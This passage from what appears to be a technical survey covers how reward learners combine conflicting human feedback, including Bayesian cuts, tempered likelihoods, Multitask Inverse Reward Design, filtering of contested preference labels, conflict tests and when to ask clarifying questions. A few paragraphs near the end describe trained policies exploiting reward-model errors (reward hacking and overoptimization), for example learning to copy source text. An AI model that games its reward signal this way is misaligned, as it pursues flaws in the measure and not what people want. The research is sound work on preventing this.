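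A cut can change conclusions a great deal. *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models* (Plummer, 2015) used data from 13 countries on human papillomavirus (HPV) infection and cervical cancer. Plummer trusted the infection surveys, but the cancer data depended on a speculative formula linking infection rates to cancer rates, so Plummer barred the cancer data from changing the estimated infection rates. The resulting estimates of how steeply cancer rises with infection hardly overlapped with those from the model without the cut.

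Plummer also found that the standard software computed cuts incorrectly. Three versions of its sampling algorithm, which should have agreed, converged to three different answers. A sound alternative is to draw many values of r from the trusted posterior (Plummer used 1,000) and fit θ separately for each. With neural reward models, a developer could approximate this by training several models on the trusted feedback, freezing them, and fitting the untrusted source's parameters to each one. With more than two sources, the developer also has to decide where to put the cuts. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (Liu and Goudie, 2022) proposes a general approach to this problem.

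### Between a cut and full updating

Barring a source completely wastes whatever it gets right. Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, combine tempering with a cut:

p_smi(r, θ, θ̃ | T, U) = p_η(r, θ̃ | T, U) · p(θ | U, r)

where

p_η(r, θ̃ | T, U) ∝ p(T | r) · p(U | r, θ̃)^η · p(r, θ̃)

In semi-modular inference, the learner first estimates r and θ̃, a temporary copy of θ, together from the trusted source and the untrusted source tempered by η. It then discards θ̃ and estimates θ again from the untrusted source at full strength, given r. This gives the cut posterior at η = 0 and full Bayesian updating at η = 1. Carmona and Nicholls note that the second step does not affect r. Many reward learners need only r, so for them semi-modular inference reduces to tempering.

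In their simulated test, 25 unbiased but noisy measurements were combined with 50 more precise ones that were too high by 1. The prior on the bias was again too optimistic, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For each of 1,000 datasets, they chose the η with the best predictive score, which was strictly between 0 and 1 in 36% of the datasets. Semi-modular inference estimated the true value more accurately than the cut in 46% of the datasets and less accurately in 0.2%. They could calculate the score exactly because they knew how the data were generated. A learner that has to estimate the score would probably do somewhat worse.

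A badly biased source can still help here because it reduces random error. With these settings, the expected squared error is 0.16 for the cut, 0.20 for full updating and 0.14 for the best fixed η, which is only about 0.03. The bias term already limits the untrusted source's influence on the estimate of r, so mild tempering makes little difference.

The choice also matters in real data. Carmona and Nicholls reanalyzed evidence on whether farmers around the first Mesopotamian cities used less manure as settlements grew. Predictive performance was best at η = 0.82, where the odds in favor of the hypothesis were 117 to 1, compared with 5.5 to 1 with the cut.

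### Choosing η

Bissiri and colleagues list several ways to set the weight but don't recommend a particular one. One is to decide how many observations the prior is worth. Another is to make the posterior as wide as a conventional confidence interval. Three more fully developed methods use different information, and only the first checks one source against another.

**Predictive performance on the trusted source.** Lin, Tarp and Evans (2023), in *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood*, wanted to add health records to a randomized drug trial. Randomization makes the trial trustworthy but small. The records are plentiful, but hidden differences between patients who took the drug and those who did not can bias them. The method tempers only the records:

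1. Take a grid of values of η from 0 to 1.
2. For each value, compute the posterior from the trial and the tempered records.
3. Estimate how well that posterior predicts trial patients left out of the calculation.
4. Keep the η with the best score.

The method was tested on simulated datasets that each paired a 500-patient trial with 1,000 records, and the results are averages over 500 datasets for each level of hidden bias. The last column shows how much adding the records reduced the squared error in the estimate of the drug's average effect, compared with using the trial alone.

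| Strength of hidden bias | Average η chosen | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 54% |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1% |

The method used good records and nearly ignored bad ones, without needing the size of their bias as an input. When the records had no bias, it chose an η of 0.80 on average, below the ideal of 1. Lin and colleagues prove that if the bias does not shrink as data accumulate, the chosen η goes to zero. This solves the problem of Alice's 50 bookings, as long as the learner keeps re-estimating η.

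**Information matching**, from Holmes and Walker's *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017), sets η so that one observation is expected to provide as much information as it would if the model were correct. η² equals the information expected under the best-fitting model divided by the average information in the actual data. The method needs a proper prior and a full probability model, but no trusted source.

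The main example fits a Poisson model, which assumes that the mean and variance are equal, to 1,000 counts with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44. With the true mean and variance, the formula gives an η of about 0.68, a fairly mild correction. For the posterior to be as wide as the real sampling error in the mean, η would have to be about 0.23.

A more serious problem for conflicts between sources is that information matching could increase a biased source's influence. Holmes and Walker note that the formula gives a weight above 1 when the data vary less than the model predicts, and a biased source can be very consistent.

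**SafeBayes** also uses only the source's own data. For each candidate η, it goes through the data in order and computes the tempered posterior from the items so far. It then records the log loss expected on the next item when a parameter value is drawn at random from that posterior. It selects the η with the lowest total loss. An ordinary Bayesian score would instead average the predictions of all the parameter values before taking the log. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that a mixture of parameter values can predict well even though each one predicts badly, and the SafeBayes score penalizes this.

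One test of SafeBayes used polynomials of degree up to 50 to fit 100 points whose true curve was a flat line. About half of the points lay exactly on the line at a single spot and the rest were noisy, but the model wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere. Standard Bayes fitted curves to the noise, while SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and performed very well. In the main experiments, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct. Choosing η by the ordinary Bayesian score did not work, because this tended to give values near 1.

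SafeBayes takes a lot of computation because it needs a new posterior after every item for each value of η. With the 25 values in the main experiments and 1,000 comparisons, that would be 25,000 posteriors. It also tests how well a source's feedback predicts more feedback from the same source, so a source with a steady bias scores very well. Lin and colleagues rejected both SafeBayes and information matching for this reason. Both methods suit models that get the noise wrong, but not sources whose bias remains however much data they supply.

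### What a reward learner would need

Lin and colleagues' method transfers fairly directly to reward learning. The developer trains a reward model on the loss for trusted feedback plus η times the loss for untrusted feedback, repeats this for several values of η, and keeps the model that best predicts held-out trusted feedback. Each loss should be a sum over items, not an average within its feedback type.

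The developer must first decide which source to trust, and cannot make that decision from held-out data. Suppose Alice books the cheapest flight five times and says five times that she prefers the fastest flight to the cheapest. If the assistant holds out one comparison, it assigns her answer a probability of 97% when it ignores the bookings and 50% when it gives them full weight. If it holds out a booking, it assigns her choice a probability of 61% when it ignores the comparisons and 11% when it gives them full weight. Testing on either source therefore favors ignoring the other, and testing on a mix of both would favor whichever source dominated the test set.

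Trust in feedback can depend on how the developer collected it, just as trust in a randomized trial depends on the trial's design. Comparisons that people made without time pressure, between options they could inspect fully, deserve more trust than demonstrations given through a clumsy controller. In the driving studies, the system's purpose determines which source to trust. For a car that carries passengers, passenger ratings are the natural standard, even if the driving data accurately show how people like to drive.

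The trusted source also has to be large enough that some items can be set aside for testing. Lin and colleagues had 500 trial patients, but a robot learner may have only 15 comparisons. With only 15, the scores for different values of η will differ mostly by chance, so a value set in advance may be safer.

The trusted feedback must also cover the behavior that matters, because demonstrations may be more biased in situations where there are no comparisons to check them. A single η, like a single β, cannot represent a source that is reliable about some features and misleading about others. Separate weights for different features could, but each weight would need its own trusted feedback.

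Both sources have to concern the same reward. Lin and colleagues assume that, among patients of the same type, the drug has the same average effect in the trial as in the records. Jacob and colleagues warn that a parameter shared by two parts of a model can take on a different meaning in each. A low η therefore does not show that the untrusted data were wrong.

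## Discounting both sources by widening the range of possible rewards

Tempering and cuts both need someone to say which source to trust, and often nobody can. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a different Alice who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have praised the toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in at weak moments. At least one signal is misleading, yet a learner that interprets each signal with the usual model for its type will be confident in both. The researchers argue that the learner should put off deciding what she wants and spread its belief over a wider range of rewards.

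If one of the sources is wrong, the learner should keep rewards that either source supports. Multiplying the likelihoods narrows the range to a compromise between the sources, as with the flights.

### Averaging the posteriors

The simplest way to do this is to compute a separate posterior from each source and average them. This simple mixture is not the method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, but it shows the main effect. For the flights, it gives:

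| | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking alone | 85% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Comparison alone | 0.1% | 33% | 67% |
| Average of the two | 42% | 24% | 33% |
| Multiplied | 2% | 96% | 2% |

The average gives each source a 50% chance of being the one to believe, so the true reward keeps at least half the probability that the better source assigns to it. Repeated feedback from one source also can't override the other. After five identical bookings, the average puts 50% on w = 0.1, while multiplication puts 95% there.

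The drawback of averaging is that agreement between sources adds no confidence. If two sources each put 85% on w = 0.1 and 15% on w = 0.5, averaging leaves those probabilities unchanged, while multiplication raises the probability of w = 0.1 to about 97%.

Averaging also leaves the five-hour compromise as the flight with the highest expected reward, but it increases how much the assistant would gain by asking Alice first. Learning her true w before booking would raise the expected reward by about 1.2 units under the average, but by only 0.06 under the multiplied posterior.

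### What the combined distribution should do

Krasheninnikov and colleagues start from two finished rewards, one per source, each a weighted sum of features. They consider an agent that has to act now but can learn more later, so it needs to keep its options open. They propose four desiderata for its distribution over rewards:

- **Mixed weights.** One source may be wrong about some features and the other about different ones. The distribution should therefore include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other.
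- **Intermediate trade-offs.** If the sources disagree about how many dollars an hour is worth, the distribution should include the values in between.
- **Informativeness.** Where both input rewards lead to the same behavior, the rewards in the distribution should too. The strong version applies feature by feature, so if both inputs make a robot use soap, every reward in the distribution should as well. The medium version applies only if the inputs agree on the whole behavior, and the weak version only if all the mixed-weight rewards agree too.
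- **Balance.** Rewards drawn from the distribution should produce each input's behavior about equally often.

No method can always satisfy both the first desideratum and the strong version of the third. Suppose one source gives 3 points for cake and none for toast, the other gives 3 for toast and none for cake, and both give 1 for pasta. A robot following either reward would not cook pasta, so strong informativeness rules pasta out. But a mixed-weight reward can take the zero for cake from one source and the zero for toast from the other, leaving pasta as the only food that earns points. A learner that relies more on what its sources agree about has less protection if both are partly wrong.

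### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Their main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds on Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, who treat a reward written by a designer as evidence about what the designer wants. Such a reward probably works in the situations the designer had in mind, but it may fail in new ones. MIRD similarly assumes that each input reward produces sensible behavior in the current environment, and it looks for rewards whose behavior lies between the two. It draws each reward in three steps:

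1. Pick a random mixing share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from an agent that pursues the first input reward with probability b and the second otherwise.
3. Find the single reward that best explains the whole set as the behavior of one noisily rational agent.

Repeating these steps builds up the distribution. In the experiments, the shares came from a distribution weighted toward the extremes, with about 41% of them within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

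Let F(r) be the average amount of each feature that an agent produces when it pursues reward r. The third step finds a reward that reproduces the average features of the simulated trajectories, so

F(r) = b · F(r₁) + (1 − b) · F(r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the inputs and b is the share of trajectories that came from r₁. If the true reward is also a weighted sum of the features, the true reward earned by following r is the same weighted average of what the two inputs would earn. An average can't be lower than its lowest part. This gives the main theorem, that following any reward in the MIRD distribution earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two inputs.

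The same argument limits the best case, because no reward in the distribution can do better than the better of the two inputs. If Alice really has w = 0.5, the cheapest and fastest flights are both worth −5 to her, so any mixture of them is worth −5, while the compromise flight is worth −3.5. The theorem covers only an agent that follows one reward drawn from the distribution. An agent that maximizes the average of many drawn rewards may do something that neither input would lead to.

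The guarantee also applies only to the environment used in the simulation. Suppose MIRD combines w = 0.1 and w = 0.9 for the four flights, with β = 1, an equal share and many simulated bookings. The single reward that reproduces the average hours and dollars gives a small bonus of about 0.18 per hour and 0.17 per dollar. This does little harm among the four flights, because it only makes the cheapest and the fastest somewhat more likely than the other two. But if the airline added a 20-hour flight for 20 dollars, that flight would rank first under this reward.

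The independent-features variant, MIRD-IF, changes only the second step, letting the simulated agents pursue any of the mixed-weight rewards, not just the two inputs. It therefore satisfies the first two desiderata but only the weak version of informativeness, and it loses the guarantee relative to the two inputs.

### Comparison with simpler methods

The simpler methods combine the weights directly, without simulating behavior. The additive method sums the two rewards into one. The Gaussian method centers a normal distribution on their average. The convex combination methods take random weighted averages, either of the two inputs or of all the mixed-weight rewards. The uniform points method gives every mixed-weight reward the same probability. The table shows which desiderata each method satisfies.

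| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Informativeness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | No | No | Medium | No |
| Gaussian | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| Convex, two inputs | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| Convex, mixed weights | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen, with five random seeds for each result. A robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't undo any of these steps. Its planner penalizes actions that would make the rewards in the distribution harder to pursue later.

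With the cake, toast and pasta rewards described above, the agent kept the flour under the four methods that include mixed weights. Under MIRD and convex combinations of the inputs, it made dough, which rules out pasta. Under the additive method, it went on to make cake or toast. Whether dough counts as a success depends on which desideratum matters more.

In another test, the researchers set one reward by hand to favor cake. The learner inferred the other reward from a cake already in the kitchen, which a person had presumably wanted. Every method except the Gaussian one made another cake. The Gaussian's spread is fixed in advance and doesn't shrink when the sources agree, so that method still gave a probability of about 22% that cake was bad.

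The last test set the reward for toast at 1 and varied the reward for cake from 0.01 to 0.7. The best response was to make dough and then wait. The additive method always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor toast because of its larger reward. They compare the behavior that each reward produces, and even a small reward for cake leads to making cake if nothing else is rewarded. They sometimes did nothing, because the inferred rewards could penalize dough.

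These are useful illustrations, but the researchers designed each case to test a particular desired property, and no people gave feedback. They also left out active learning, one of the two main uses they intended for the distribution.

MIRD would be hard to scale up. It needs a list of every state and a model of what each action does, and it has to solve a full inverse reinforcement learning problem for every reward it draws. If the inputs differ on 20 features, MIRD-IF also has to handle about a million mixed-weight rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest using Bayesian neural networks to represent the distribution instead. They also note that a policy trained by imitation could replace one of the input rewards.

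No published method appears to extend MIRD directly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites MIRD and proves that two sources with different kinds of ambiguity narrow down the reward more together than either does alone. This is a good reason to combine accurate sources, but it does not help when one of them is wrong.

### Deleting contested data

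Developers of large reward models often use a blunter method and delete the items on which their sources disagree. A large dataset usually has enough items left to train on, but for Alice's flights, this would remove both pieces of feedback and leave only the prior.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labeled the steps of math solutions in two ways. One method continued the solution from each step eight times and checked whether any attempt reached the right answer. The other asked a language model to judge each step. They kept only the solutions where both methods located the error at the same step, about 40% of 860,000. On a test of finding errors, a model trained on this filtered set did much better than one trained on the first method's labels and about as well as one trained on the second's. Filtering therefore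 worked about as well as using the better source, without anyone having to know which source was better, though both methods still had to label all the data.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, combine several reward sources by converting each one's score gap for a pair of answers into a probability p that the preferred answer is really better. The combined probability is

P = Πp / (Πp + Π(1 − p))

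where the products run over the sources. Two sources at 0.9 give 0.99, but one at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.5, so contested pairs rank low. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers scored by AI, raised win rates on a standard benchmark by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with training on all of it. The formula is again a product of probabilities, but here a conflict only removes a pair from the training data.

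*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) also found that a reward model trained only on "robust" pairs led to a better policy than one trained on the full dataset. Flipping contested labels is riskier than deleting them. When *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested existing reward models as filters, people agreed with 69% to 72% of the models' decisions to keep a label but only 57% to 61% of their decisions to flip one. The paper reports high agreement for its own filter.

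Deleting contradictory labels does not always help. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, compared two reward models, one trained on pairs where three annotators agreed and the other on every label, including contradictory ones. On a test set of unanimous pairs, the first scored 70.9% and the second 70.6%, up from 66.8% before training. The contradictory labels apparently did little harm, though factual tasks may need stricter agreement, according to the report.

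### When the contested items are informative

People often disagree about which of two answers is better because the answers are close in quality, and such pairs can teach a model subtle distinctions. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries. The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate model, and the set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate. The table shows how well two of the models' scores correlated with expert ratings.

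| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Keeping only clear cases helped the model recognize factual consistency but made it worse at judging coherence and relevance. A summarizer trained with the high-agreement model did not improve on two of three automatic quality measures. The study covers only one task, but its results are a good reason not to filter for agreement alone.

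It may also help to use contested pairs differently. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that pairs with nearly equal scores hurt direct preference optimization, but that the chatbot improved when trained to imitate the preferred answer from each of these pairs. This in effect turns an unreliable comparison into a demonstration, which can be worth imitating even if it is not clearly better than the alternative.

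A filter should also distinguish a source that is unsure from two sources that are confident in opposite directions. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) favor pairs with a large gap under a reward model and a small gap under the chatbot's own implicit reward, because the chatbot has most to learn from them. In one case, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the implicit reward scored the right one 5.5 points higher. Subtracting the signed gaps gives 11.7, which would make this faulty label look extremely valuable. They subtract the sizes of the gaps instead, which gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. This is only a partial fix, because a pair with gaps of 12 and −2 would still score 10.

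### Errors that the sources share

Deletion also keeps any mistake that all the sources make. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for language models that judge pairs of answers. Across ten judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. They estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation, which gives about 3.5 here. Stronger judges were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

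MIRD has a similar weakness. If both input rewards lead to the same bad behavior, so does every reward in its distribution. One person's demonstrations and comparisons may well share errors, since the same habits and gaps in knowledge can affect both. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes, because agreement alone cannot reveal them.

### Keeping the disagreement

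Disagreement between people can also be information about what they want. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that preferences diverged in 39% of pairs in one dataset of human comparisons and ratings and in 24% of pairs in another. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Deleting these pairs would hide differences in what people want.

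*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests giving inconsistent items less weight as a softer alternative to deleting them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead keep every annotator's judgment and train the reward model to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, which can be wide where people disagree and narrow where they agree. Standard reward models often scored one answer much higher than the other even when annotators were split. The new models scored 0.16 higher at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

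## Detecting disagreement and declining to act on a contested reward

When several annotators judge the same pair of answers, a developer can count how often they disagree. One person's demonstrations and comparisons usually cover different behavior, so conflicts between them can't be counted this way. The learner has to infer what each source implies about the reward and test whether the two are compatible. If they are not, it has to decide whether to act anyway.

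### Predicting one source from the other

The most direct way to detect disagreement is to fit the learner on one source of feedback and check how well it predicts the other. The table shows this test for Alice, who booked the cheapest flight but said she prefers the fastest flight to the cheapest.

| Learner fitted on | Probability of her answer | Probability of her booking |
|---|---|---|
| The other source only | 8% | 4% |
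| Both sources | 50% | 12% |

A learner fitted to both sources settles on a compromise between them, so neither source looks very surprising afterwards. Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, explain that checks tend to miss problems when they test a model on the same data used to fit it. Fitting the learner without one source and then testing it on that source avoids this.

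At the usual 5% threshold, the booking would count as a conflict but the answer would not, although the disagreement is the same. A single comparison has only two possible outcomes, so it cannot be very surprising unless the learner is nearly certain beforehand. After five identical bookings, the predicted chance of her answer falls to 0.2%.

*Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013) compares the parameters instead of the predictions. It fits the two sources separately, draws a value of the shared parameter from each posterior, and subtracts one from the other. If D is the difference, the conflict p-value is

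p = 2 · min(P(D ≤ 0), P(D > 0))

which is small when one source almost always implies the larger value. Take again the two sources whose reports average 2 and 6, with a noise standard deviation of 2. With one report per source, p is 0.16, so noise could easily explain the gap. With four reports per source it is 0.005.

A reward with many features needs many such tests, each of which requires refitting the model. At a 5% threshold, 20 tests on consistent sources would produce one false alarm on average. The same paper suggests using methods that control the share of alarms that are false. The threshold also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues describe a test that gives only an upper bound on the p-value, so its designers treated anything below 0.25 as some evidence of conflict and below 0.05 as strong evidence.

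### Checking feedback against a starting belief

A learner that forms a belief from demonstrations and then asks for comparisons can check whether the answers are surprising under that belief. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) develops the general test. The test takes a prior and a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the parameter. Its p-value is the probability, under the prior, of a summary no more likely than the one observed.

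In one of their examples, the prior puts the success rate at around 20%, and the data are ten trials. Nine successes give a p-value of about 0.0001, which is clear evidence that the data conflict with the prior, whereas one success gives 0.74. For a reward learner, the prior would be the belief formed from the demonstrations, and the trials would be the person's answers.

The test cannot detect a conflict when the demonstrations barely constrain the reward, because they leave the prior vague. With a flat prior, every number of successes from zero to ten is equally likely, so the p-value is always 1. The test also assumes that the model of the data is correct, so a developer should check that separately. If the learner has the wrong choice set for the comparisons, the p-value may be low even though the demonstrations were fine.

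A conflict between the prior and the data can be statistically clear but too small to matter. To check, Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the conclusion with the one a flat prior would give. With nine successes in ten trials, the most probable success rate is 39% under the original prior and 90% under the flat one, so this conflict matters a great deal. The gap shrinks as data accumulate, and after 437 trials it can be at most five percentage points. But collecting more data is a remedy only if the prior is at fault. If the comparisons are biased, adding more of them hides the conflict without correcting the bias.

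### Disagreement between reward models

With neural networks, a developer can train a separate reward model on each type of feedback and measure how much the models' predictions differ. A large difference suggests that the types conflict. This comparison will probably miss the conflict if all the models are trained on the same mixture of feedback and differ only in their random seeds, because they will learn much the same compromise.

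Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that two models trained on comparisons can give very different scores and still agree on every preference, so the learner should compare the reward gaps between options rather than the raw rewards. The reward fitted to Alice's booking (w = 0.1) puts the cheapest flight 6.4 units above the fastest, and the reward fitted to her answer (w = 0.9) puts it 6.4 units below. There is no standard threshold for how far apart two gaps must be to count as disagreement, but a developer could compare their difference with the difference between models trained on the same type of feedback with different seeds.

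Models can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce exploitation of reward-model errors but do not eliminate it. In one dataset, people slightly preferred summaries that copied from the source text, and training against the ensemble turned this into a strong tendency to copy. The paper suggests that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty about examples far from the training data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors. It also cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing new comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

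### How well the learner can explain one input

A learner can also estimate β separately for each piece of feedback. If no reward it can represent makes the feedback look like a sensible choice, the estimate will be low. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses low estimates to detect when a person cares about something missing from the robot's list of features.

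For demonstrations, the robot keeps a joint belief about the feature weights and β. It raises a flag if the most probable β is below a preset threshold for every possible set of weights. It can then stop and ask, or discard the input and carry on.

Corrections need a faster method, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. The robot compares the person's push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and estimates

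β = k / (2m · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and m is the weight on the person's effort. Someone who pushes an arm sideways to keep a cup upright has used far more force than the small change in height required, so β is low if height is the only feature the robot knows. Instead of a fixed cutoff, the robot uses labeled examples to turn β into a probability that it understands the push, and it learns less from pushes it probably doesn't understand.

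Twelve people corrected a robot arm in four household tasks. When they corrected a feature the robot did not know about, estimating β led to lower regret than using a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the robot knew the feature, regret did not differ significantly, so estimating β did not noticeably slow ordinary learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning when β was estimated, though they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the tasks.

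The method fails when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. Bobu and colleagues asked people to move a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, which the robot could not represent. From one starting position, some demonstrations also kept the cup far from a laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop.

This test alone would also miss Alice's conflict, because one value of w explains her booking well and another explains her answer well. The conflict appears only if the learner takes the reward from one source and estimates β for the other. At w = 0.9, the cheapest flight is the worst of the four, so the best-fitting non-negative β for her booking is zero.

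None of these tests can detect a bias that both sources share. If low prices also tempted Alice when she answered questions, she would say she prefers the cheapest flight. A learner fitted on her booking would have given that answer a probability of 92%, so the two sources would look consistent.

### When a question is worth its cost

After finding a conflict, a learner can act on its best guess, hedge by choosing something tolerable under several rewards, ask the person, or leave the decision to them. Whether to ask depends on how much the answer is likely to improve the decision. If the learner acts now, the best it can expect is

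value of acting = max over a of E[r(a)]

where a is an action and the average is over its current belief about the reward. If it asks first, it can choose a different action for each answer y, so

value of asking = E over y of (max over a of E[r(a) | y]) − cost

Asking is worthwhile when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the penalty for asking. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) proves the same rule in terms of expected loss. The expected gain cannot be negative, because the learner could ignore the answer. It is zero if no answer would change the learner's action, and *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that such a question has no value as information, however uncertain the learner is.

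The gain from a perfect answer equals the expected regret of acting now, and is an upper limit on the value of any question. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses this quantity to model when people ask for clarification. The table shows it for the multiplied and averaged beliefs about Alice from earlier, along with the gain from asking an ordinary question, whether she prefers the cheapest flight or the second fastest (with β = 1).

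| Belief | Acting now | After a perfect answer | Gain from a perfect answer | Gain from the ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods multiplied | −3.50 | −3.44 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Two posteriors averaged | −3.39 | −2.21 | 1.18 | 0.75 |

Suppose that interrupting Alice reduces reward by 0.3 units. With the averaged posteriors, the question is clearly worth asking, but with the multiplied likelihoods, the assistant would book the same flight whatever she answered, so it would not ask even if the penalty were almost zero. A learner that multiplies likelihoods therefore needs a separate conflict test, and should widen its belief before it calculates the value of a question.

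The penalty for asking a question has to be on the same scale as the reward. Comparisons alone do not determine that scale, so a developer has to choose it before setting the penalty.

If Alice chooses well, leaving the booking to her is like asking a question she answers perfectly, though it demands more of her. But if she books cheap flights on impulse and regrets them, leaving the decision to her repeats the mistake. Her answer to a question can also be biased, in which case the learner has a third contested signal. Asking her which source to trust may not help much either, as Ellis and Huang's lottery study suggests. Asking about the flights themselves, while showing her the prices and durations, seems more likely to help. For a learner that can choose which type of feedback to request, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes the type that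 would narrow down the reward most in the worst case.

### Tests of the asking rule

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to assistants built on language models. Its method, REVOIR, has the model list possible intentions behind a request and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. The model then simulates the user's answers to several candidate questions and estimates how good the best response would be after each answer. It asks only if the value of asking, minus the time the user needs to read and reply, is higher than the value of acting.

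When the assistant's first answer to an ambiguous factual question was final, a version that chose questions by information gain was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked considerably more questions. Many of these presumably reduced uncertainty that made little difference to the answer. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, because answering had become another way to learn what the user wanted.

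In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about six points, but only when it had examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it roughly matched that assistant while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

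Language models simulated the users, and the uncertainty came from vague requests, not from conflicting feedback. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss a question that is useful only when combined with another.

### Acting on the worst case

A learner that cannot ask for clarification can choose the action whose lowest reward across several reward models is highest. With two reward models for Alice, one at w = 0.1 and the other at w = 0.9, the worst case is −8.2 for the cheapest and fastest flights, −5.6 for the second fastest and −4.7 for the second cheapest. The rule again picks the second cheapest flight, the five-hour compromise, this time because its worst case is the least bad. The learner makes this choice without becoming confident that Alice wants that flight.

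The result depends on the zero point of each reward. If the second model added 7 to all its rewards, its preferences would stay the same, but the rule would now pick the cheapest flight. The models therefore need a common baseline. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts an average over answers to the same prompt from each reward before taking the minimum across its ensemble.

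Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A larger reward model served as the simulated oracle, and in some tests the researchers flipped 25% of its comparisons. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the general idea behind penalties like the variance term as pessimism, or assigning a lower reward where the reward model is uncertain.

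When the reward models picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final true score over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, stronger selection on the ensemble's mean score eventually lowered the true score. Using the minimum score or penalizing variance prevented this. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small KL weight of 0.01, whereas a single model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

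This is good evidence that pessimism protects against random errors in a reward model. But all five models learned from the same comparisons, so the experiment did not test conflicting sources. Coste and colleagues note that taking the minimum can be too cautious. With one reward model per feedback type, a single badly biased type could block every good action, and adding more types would make this more likely. The variance penalty is adjustable, but someone has to choose its weight.

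### Passing uncertain cases on

A system can hand over only the cases it is unsure about, instead of being cautious everywhere. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model that outputs an uncertainty score for each pair of answers. The score starts at 1 and rises with distance from the training data. Pairs that score above a threshold go to a slower, more accurate judge. The judge in their tests was the language model DeepSeek-R1, but they suggest the same method could send pairs to people. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of 11,943 comparisons.

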